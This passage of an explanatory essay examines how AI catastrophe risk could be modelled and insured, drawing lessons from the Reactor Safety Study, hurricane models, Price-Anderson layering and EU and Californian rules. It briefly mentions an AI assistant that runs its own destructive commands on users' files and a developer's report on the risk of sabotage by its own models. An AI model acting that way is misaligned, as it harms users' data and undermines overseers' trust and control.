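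Sensitivity analysis helps in choosing which trial to run. The modeller varies one input at a time across its plausible range and records how far the result moves. For the file-store assistant with ten million users who run its commands themselves, the average annual loss was $250,000. With invented ranges, the analysis might look like this:

| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Average annual loss |
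|---|---|---|---|
| Users who ask for a tidy-up | 10% | 8% to 12% | $200,000 to $300,000 |
| Requests that produce a destructive command | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500 | $125,000 to $500,000 |
| Mistakes that users miss | 5% | 1% to 20% | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Stores with no usable backup | 50% | 30% to 70% | $150,000 to $350,000 |

The share of mistakes that users miss matters most, so a trial with more users would be more useful than another survey of backups. Workshop participants also suggested *Shapley values*, which measure each input's contribution to a result by averaging it over every order in which the modeller could add the inputs. If the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least coherent.

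A coherent model can still be wrong, for instance if nobody told the modellers that the assistant had started running its own commands. Comparing the model with an independently built one might expose the error, as might an outside reviewer who asked how the assistant works today.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s. The Reactor Safety Study, published by the NRC in October 1975, was the first full-scale attempt to calculate the risk from nuclear power plants, and there were very few accidents to learn from. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led more than 50 contractors and officials for about three years. They examined two reactors and estimated the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the NRC, reports that the head of the agency that began the work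 told Congress a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Critics objected that poker odds are far more certain than the odds of a reactor accident.

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts to review Rasmussen's study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound, although one member doubted that it could ever give high confidence in a very low figure. They were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the margin of error, because the team had too little data, made statistical mistakes and could not properly quantify faults that disable several safeguards at once. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. Some of the team's choices, such as giving no credit for operators' ability to improvise during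 an accident, pushed the estimate up, and the reviewers saw no way to work out whether these outweighed the other errors.

The reviewers also found the calculations so hard to follow that proper peer review had been nearly impossible. The executive summary, which most politicians and journalists read instead of the full report, played down both the uncertainty and the consequences of an accident. People had used it to argue that reactors were acceptably safe, and the reviewers wanted the NRC to discourage this. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

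Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after equipment faults and human errors led to a small loss of coolant. Rasmussen's team had ranked small coolant losses and human error among the important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. The study had correctly identified important sources of risk, even though nobody could rely on its estimate of the total risk.

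The total is still in dispute. By the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had suffered three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. A rough calculation shows how well different estimates fit that record:

| Estimated frequency per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 15,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
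|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 3 | 58% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.75 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.05% |

The record is very hard to reconcile with 1 in 100,000, and it casts doubt on the 1975 figure without ruling it out. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) went further, using Bayesian methods and some simplifying assumptions to conclude that the record rules out the industry's analyses at a very high level of confidence.

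A global count mixes very different reactors, though, and Chernobyl's was nothing like the two that Rasmussen's team examined. It also gives an accident in 1979 the same weight as one today. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used near misses, mainly at Western reactors, to estimate how often core damage occurs. They found major improvements since Three Mile Island and a recent frequency close to the estimate from the plants' own models. One of them worked at a Swiss nuclear plant, a possible conflict of interest, but the method is a reasonable answer to the objection that old accidents are weak evidence about current reactors.

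After Fukushima, critics also complained that the risk models had not predicted the sequence of events there (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*). Budnitz, who had served on the 1978 review, was more favorable about the 1975 study, saying some 40 years later that it had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right".

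Even a correct frequency would leave the average loss uncertain. SGR's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* reports that moderate and large accidents became less common after Three Mile Island, but that Fukushima was more severe than all the other accidents in that period combined. An average loss calculated from the accidents up to 2010 would have proved far too low a year later.

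### Hurricane models before and after Andrew

Hurricane modellers have had more chances to test their predictions, and one early success established their industry. Before 1992, most insurers set hurricane premiums from their own past claims. Those claims were a poor guide to losses from the next storm, because few severe storms had struck Florida in the previous quarter-century while builders had added many houses along its coast. For a 1986 study of how insurers would cope with a disastrous year, an industry group assumed two hurricanes costing $7 billion each.

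Hurricane Andrew hit the coast south of Miami in August 1992. Within hours AIR, a small modelling firm, estimated that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, which many insurers refused to believe. The losses came to about $15.5 billion, and at least 11 insurers failed. Catastrophe models soon became standard, and in 1995 Florida set up a commission of experts to review the hurricane models that insurers use to justify their rates.

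After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the first estimates of insured losses from those models mostly fell between $10 billion and $25 billion, but insurers eventually paid about $41 billion. The models had not allowed for the failure of the levees that protected New Orleans.

RMS, another modelling firm, then consulted a small panel of hurricane scientists and raised its estimate of average losses in Florida and along the Gulf coast by about 40% for the next five years. No major hurricane made landfall in the United States in that time, but this is only weak evidence against the increase. Suppose the old model implied 0.6 major landfalls a year and the new one 0.8. Five years without a major landfall would have a 5% chance under the old rate and a 2% chance under the new one, so the evidence favours the old rate by less than three to one. Since five years of excellent data can't settle this question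 about hurricanes, outcomes alone will not settle much about AI systems that developers replace every few months.

### Buyers who prefer the lower number

The people who pay for a risk model often prefer a particular result. A developer that wants to release a product would like a low estimate, and so would a firm that has to buy insurance. Insurers may want a high estimate when they ask a regulator to approve a rate increase and a low one when they buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

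Choosing the lowest of several estimates can understate the risk even when every modeller is honest. Suppose the true average annual loss is $100 million and three firms each produce a model. Each model is independently and equally likely to estimate $50 million, $100 million or $150 million, so none is biased. A buyer who sees all three and picks the lowest will end up with $50 million 19 times out of 27, and with an average of $67 million, which is a third too low.

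Competition between insurers has the same effect, because customers buy from whichever insurer underestimates the risk most. Insurers soon learn of the mistake from their losses when an outage happens every few years, but with catastrophes, a cautious insurer may lose customers for decades before anyone learns that it was right.

A regulator could weaken this incentive by choosing the model itself, or by requiring developers to name their modeller before they see any results. Publishing every estimate a developer commissioned would also help. Some bias will remain, because a modelling firm that wants repeat business has a reason to produce the estimates its client prefers.

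### Who should maintain it

| Maintainer | Access | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best for its own systems, poor for rivals' systems and for victims | Low | Days to weeks |
| Insurer | Claims, and whatever customers disclose | Moderate, because it pays for its mistakes up to its limits | Weeks to a year |
| Independent body | Whatever developers agree to or the law requires | High, if developers don't choose or fund it | Weeks to months |
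| Government agency | Can compel disclosure and use secret intelligence | High from developers, lower from politicians | Often slow |
| International panel | Mostly published models | Exposed to pressure from member governments | Years |

If insurers maintained the model, they would have a strong reason to model common losses well, because they lose money when they are wrong, but little reason to model the worst losses. An insurer whose contract pays at most $50 million loses no more on a $5 trillion catastrophe than on a $50 million accident.

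The last row describes a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which compares independent teams' models and reports on them jointly. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report liked the idea of synthesis but had doubts about using the IPCC as a template. The IPCC works by consensus, which lets governments push for conservative estimates, and its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. Developers and the countries that host them would have even stronger commercial reasons to press for low figures. The IPCC also takes several years to complete each assessment, which is too long for a decision about an AI model that will be obsolete by then.

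Some participants thought developers should have to build the basic models and outsiders should test and extend them, and warned that nobody should sell services to a developer and later audit it. Dividing the work between developers and outsiders this way seems right. Only the developer can update exposure from its own logs every day, so it should do that work. An independent body with a legal right to the records could then rerun the model and publish its own figure when it disagrees. Government, rather than either of them, should decide how much risk the public has to accept. An international panel could usefully compare methods every few years.

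### Which uses the evidence can support

Lewis and colleagues advised the NRC to use its risk models more widely to guide research, judge new designs and review regulations, but not to calculate absolute probabilities without adequate data. Jackson and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI. An estimate that only gives a lower bound may be good enough for choosing between safeguards, but using a threshold requires cautious assumptions and an upper bound.

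| Use | What has to be right | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to study next | Which inputs are most uncertain | Sensitivity analysis |
| Ranking safeguards | The order of their benefits | The same order from several models, and trials of the main steps |
| Limiting an insurer's exposure | The largest loss from one cause | Current exposure records and stress scenarios |
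| Setting a premium | The average loss within the policy's limits | Claims data, or predictions that have held up against losses |
| Approving a release | An upper bound on total risk | All of the above, with allowances for correlation and missing scenarios, and independent review |

Existing AI risk models can support the first use and, for some cyber attacks, perhaps the second. None has the evidence for the last.

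Murray and colleagues cite a Federal Aviation Administration rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence from outcomes alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, which is several decades of flying by all the world's airliners. Engineers rely instead on tests of individual parts and on backups that fail independently. An AI system has no parts with known failure rates, and its abilities tend to improve together, so a regulator could set the same threshold for AI but could not check whether anyone met it.

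### What the law asks for and what developers publish

European rules come closest to requiring a risk model. Under Measure 3.3 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories agree to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define the term. A related measure calls for estimates of probability and severity but accepts a verbal score such as "moderate". For deciding whether a risk is acceptable, Measure 4.1 says signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what the AI model can do, and may add risk estimates. A developer can therefore comply without stating the probability of any harm.

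California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds and assess catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes much the same approach. Neither law requires developers to estimate risk as a number or specifies how to calculate it.

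Developers publish many numbers, but most describe tests. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. These scores measure how much the model helped with one step towards an attack. To estimate expected deaths from them, a modeller would also need to know how many people would attempt such an attack and how often a better plan leads to a working weapon. When developers sum up the overall danger, they tend to use words. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by its own models as very low but not completely negligible, which readers could take to mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

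For now, it would be more useful for legislators to require developers to disclose the inputs to their models than to require a risk estimate. A developer free to choose its own model would probably supply a low estimate that nobody could refute. The inputs should cover how many people use each system, what permissions its agents have, what the trials found and when the developer last revised its assumptions. Other modellers could then produce competing estimates.

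### Insurance, and losses too large for it

Insurers already carry a good deal of AI risk without having priced it. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from policies that do not mention AI. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI risk. Since January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, has offered a clause that removes generative AI from general liability cover. State regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusions insurers have filed.

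A few insurers now sell policies for AI failures, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think the largest deployments will need 10 to 100 times as much and that the industry could offer cover in the billions by 2030. Many of them work in insurance, so the forecast may be optimistic. They advise insurers to keep excluding failures at the big model providers for now. Such an exclusion will be hard to apply because, without detailed logs, an insurer often can't tell whether a false answer came from the provider's model or the customer's settings.

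Proposals for larger losses borrow from nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of an American nuclear accident into layers. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million. The nuclear operators together cover about the next $13 billion, and Trout and colleagues treat the government as responsible for anything beyond that. Applying the same layers to the three invented events from the earlier example, an outage, a cyber attack and an engineered pandemic, gives:

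| Who pays | Outage ($5 billion) | Cyber attack ($50 billion) | Pandemic ($5 trillion) | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $60 million |
| Developers | $4.5 billion | $13 billion | $13 billion | $717 million |
| Government | None | $36.5 billion | $4,986.5 billion | $3.2 billion |

The government bears about 80% of the average loss and nearly all of the uncertainty. If the pandemic were ten times as likely as the modeller thought, the insurers' average loss would rise from $60 million to less than $63 million, while the government's would rise from $3.2 billion to almost $26 billion. A model could therefore be good enough to price the insurers' layer but useless for deciding what developers should pay the government for its guarantee.

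The developers' layer could be a mutual insurer. American nuclear operators have one, and Trout and colleagues credit it with helping them police each other. Under Price-Anderson, operators pay into their shared layer only after an accident, up to a fixed amount per reactor. If AI developers did the same, they wouldn't need an accurate premium in advance. But there are about 90 American power reactors and only a handful of frontier AI developers. Six equal members would each owe more than $2 billion after the cyber attack in the table, when investors might be abandoning the whole industry.

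Developers might not form a mutual voluntarily. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes a law requiring the few companies at the frontier to insure against specific catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. They could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, to comply, because the largest developers would then insure themselves and nobody outside would check their safety. The paper also proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, because the requirement could halt AI development altogether if no insurer were willing to sell cover.

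Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors, who earn high interest but lose some or all of their capital if a specified disaster occurs. This cover is expensive because investors have to put up the full amount at the start, and such bonds supply only about 0.5% of the capacity in the cyber insurance market. Some advocates hope that bond prices would reveal how likely investors think an AI catastrophe is. Trout and colleagues doubt this, because investors would know far less than the developers and would need a risk model themselves before they could set a price.

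A government backstop needs the least modelling to set up, but it gives the weakest incentive for care if it is free. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the American terrorism insurance programme, which they describe as a straight subsidy, has weakened this incentive. They would have the government attach conditions to its guarantee, such as security requirements or a contribution to the cost. Governments will probably have to pay for a large enough disaster whatever they promise beforehand, so setting conditions in advance seems better than improvising a rescue.

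### A checklist for judging a model

| Question | Reason for caution |
|---|---|
| **Units:** What harm does the result measure, and over what period? | The result is a score, or a total that mixes deaths and money at an unstated rate |
| **Exposure date:** When did the modellers last count users, permissions and fallbacks? | The count predates a major release or a large rise in use |
| **Missing scenarios:** What did they leave out, and what allowance did they make for it? | They present the listed scenarios as the total |
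| **Correlations:** Which steps or losses could occur together? | They treat every step as independent and give no reason |
| **Last update:** What changed, and what would trigger the next revision? | Nobody has named a trigger or an expiry date |
| **Independent review:** Who has rerun the model with access to its inputs? | The only reviewers work for the developer or sell it services |
| **Permitted uses:** Which decisions do the modellers say the result can support? | Someone is using a ranking of safeguards as proof that a system is safe |
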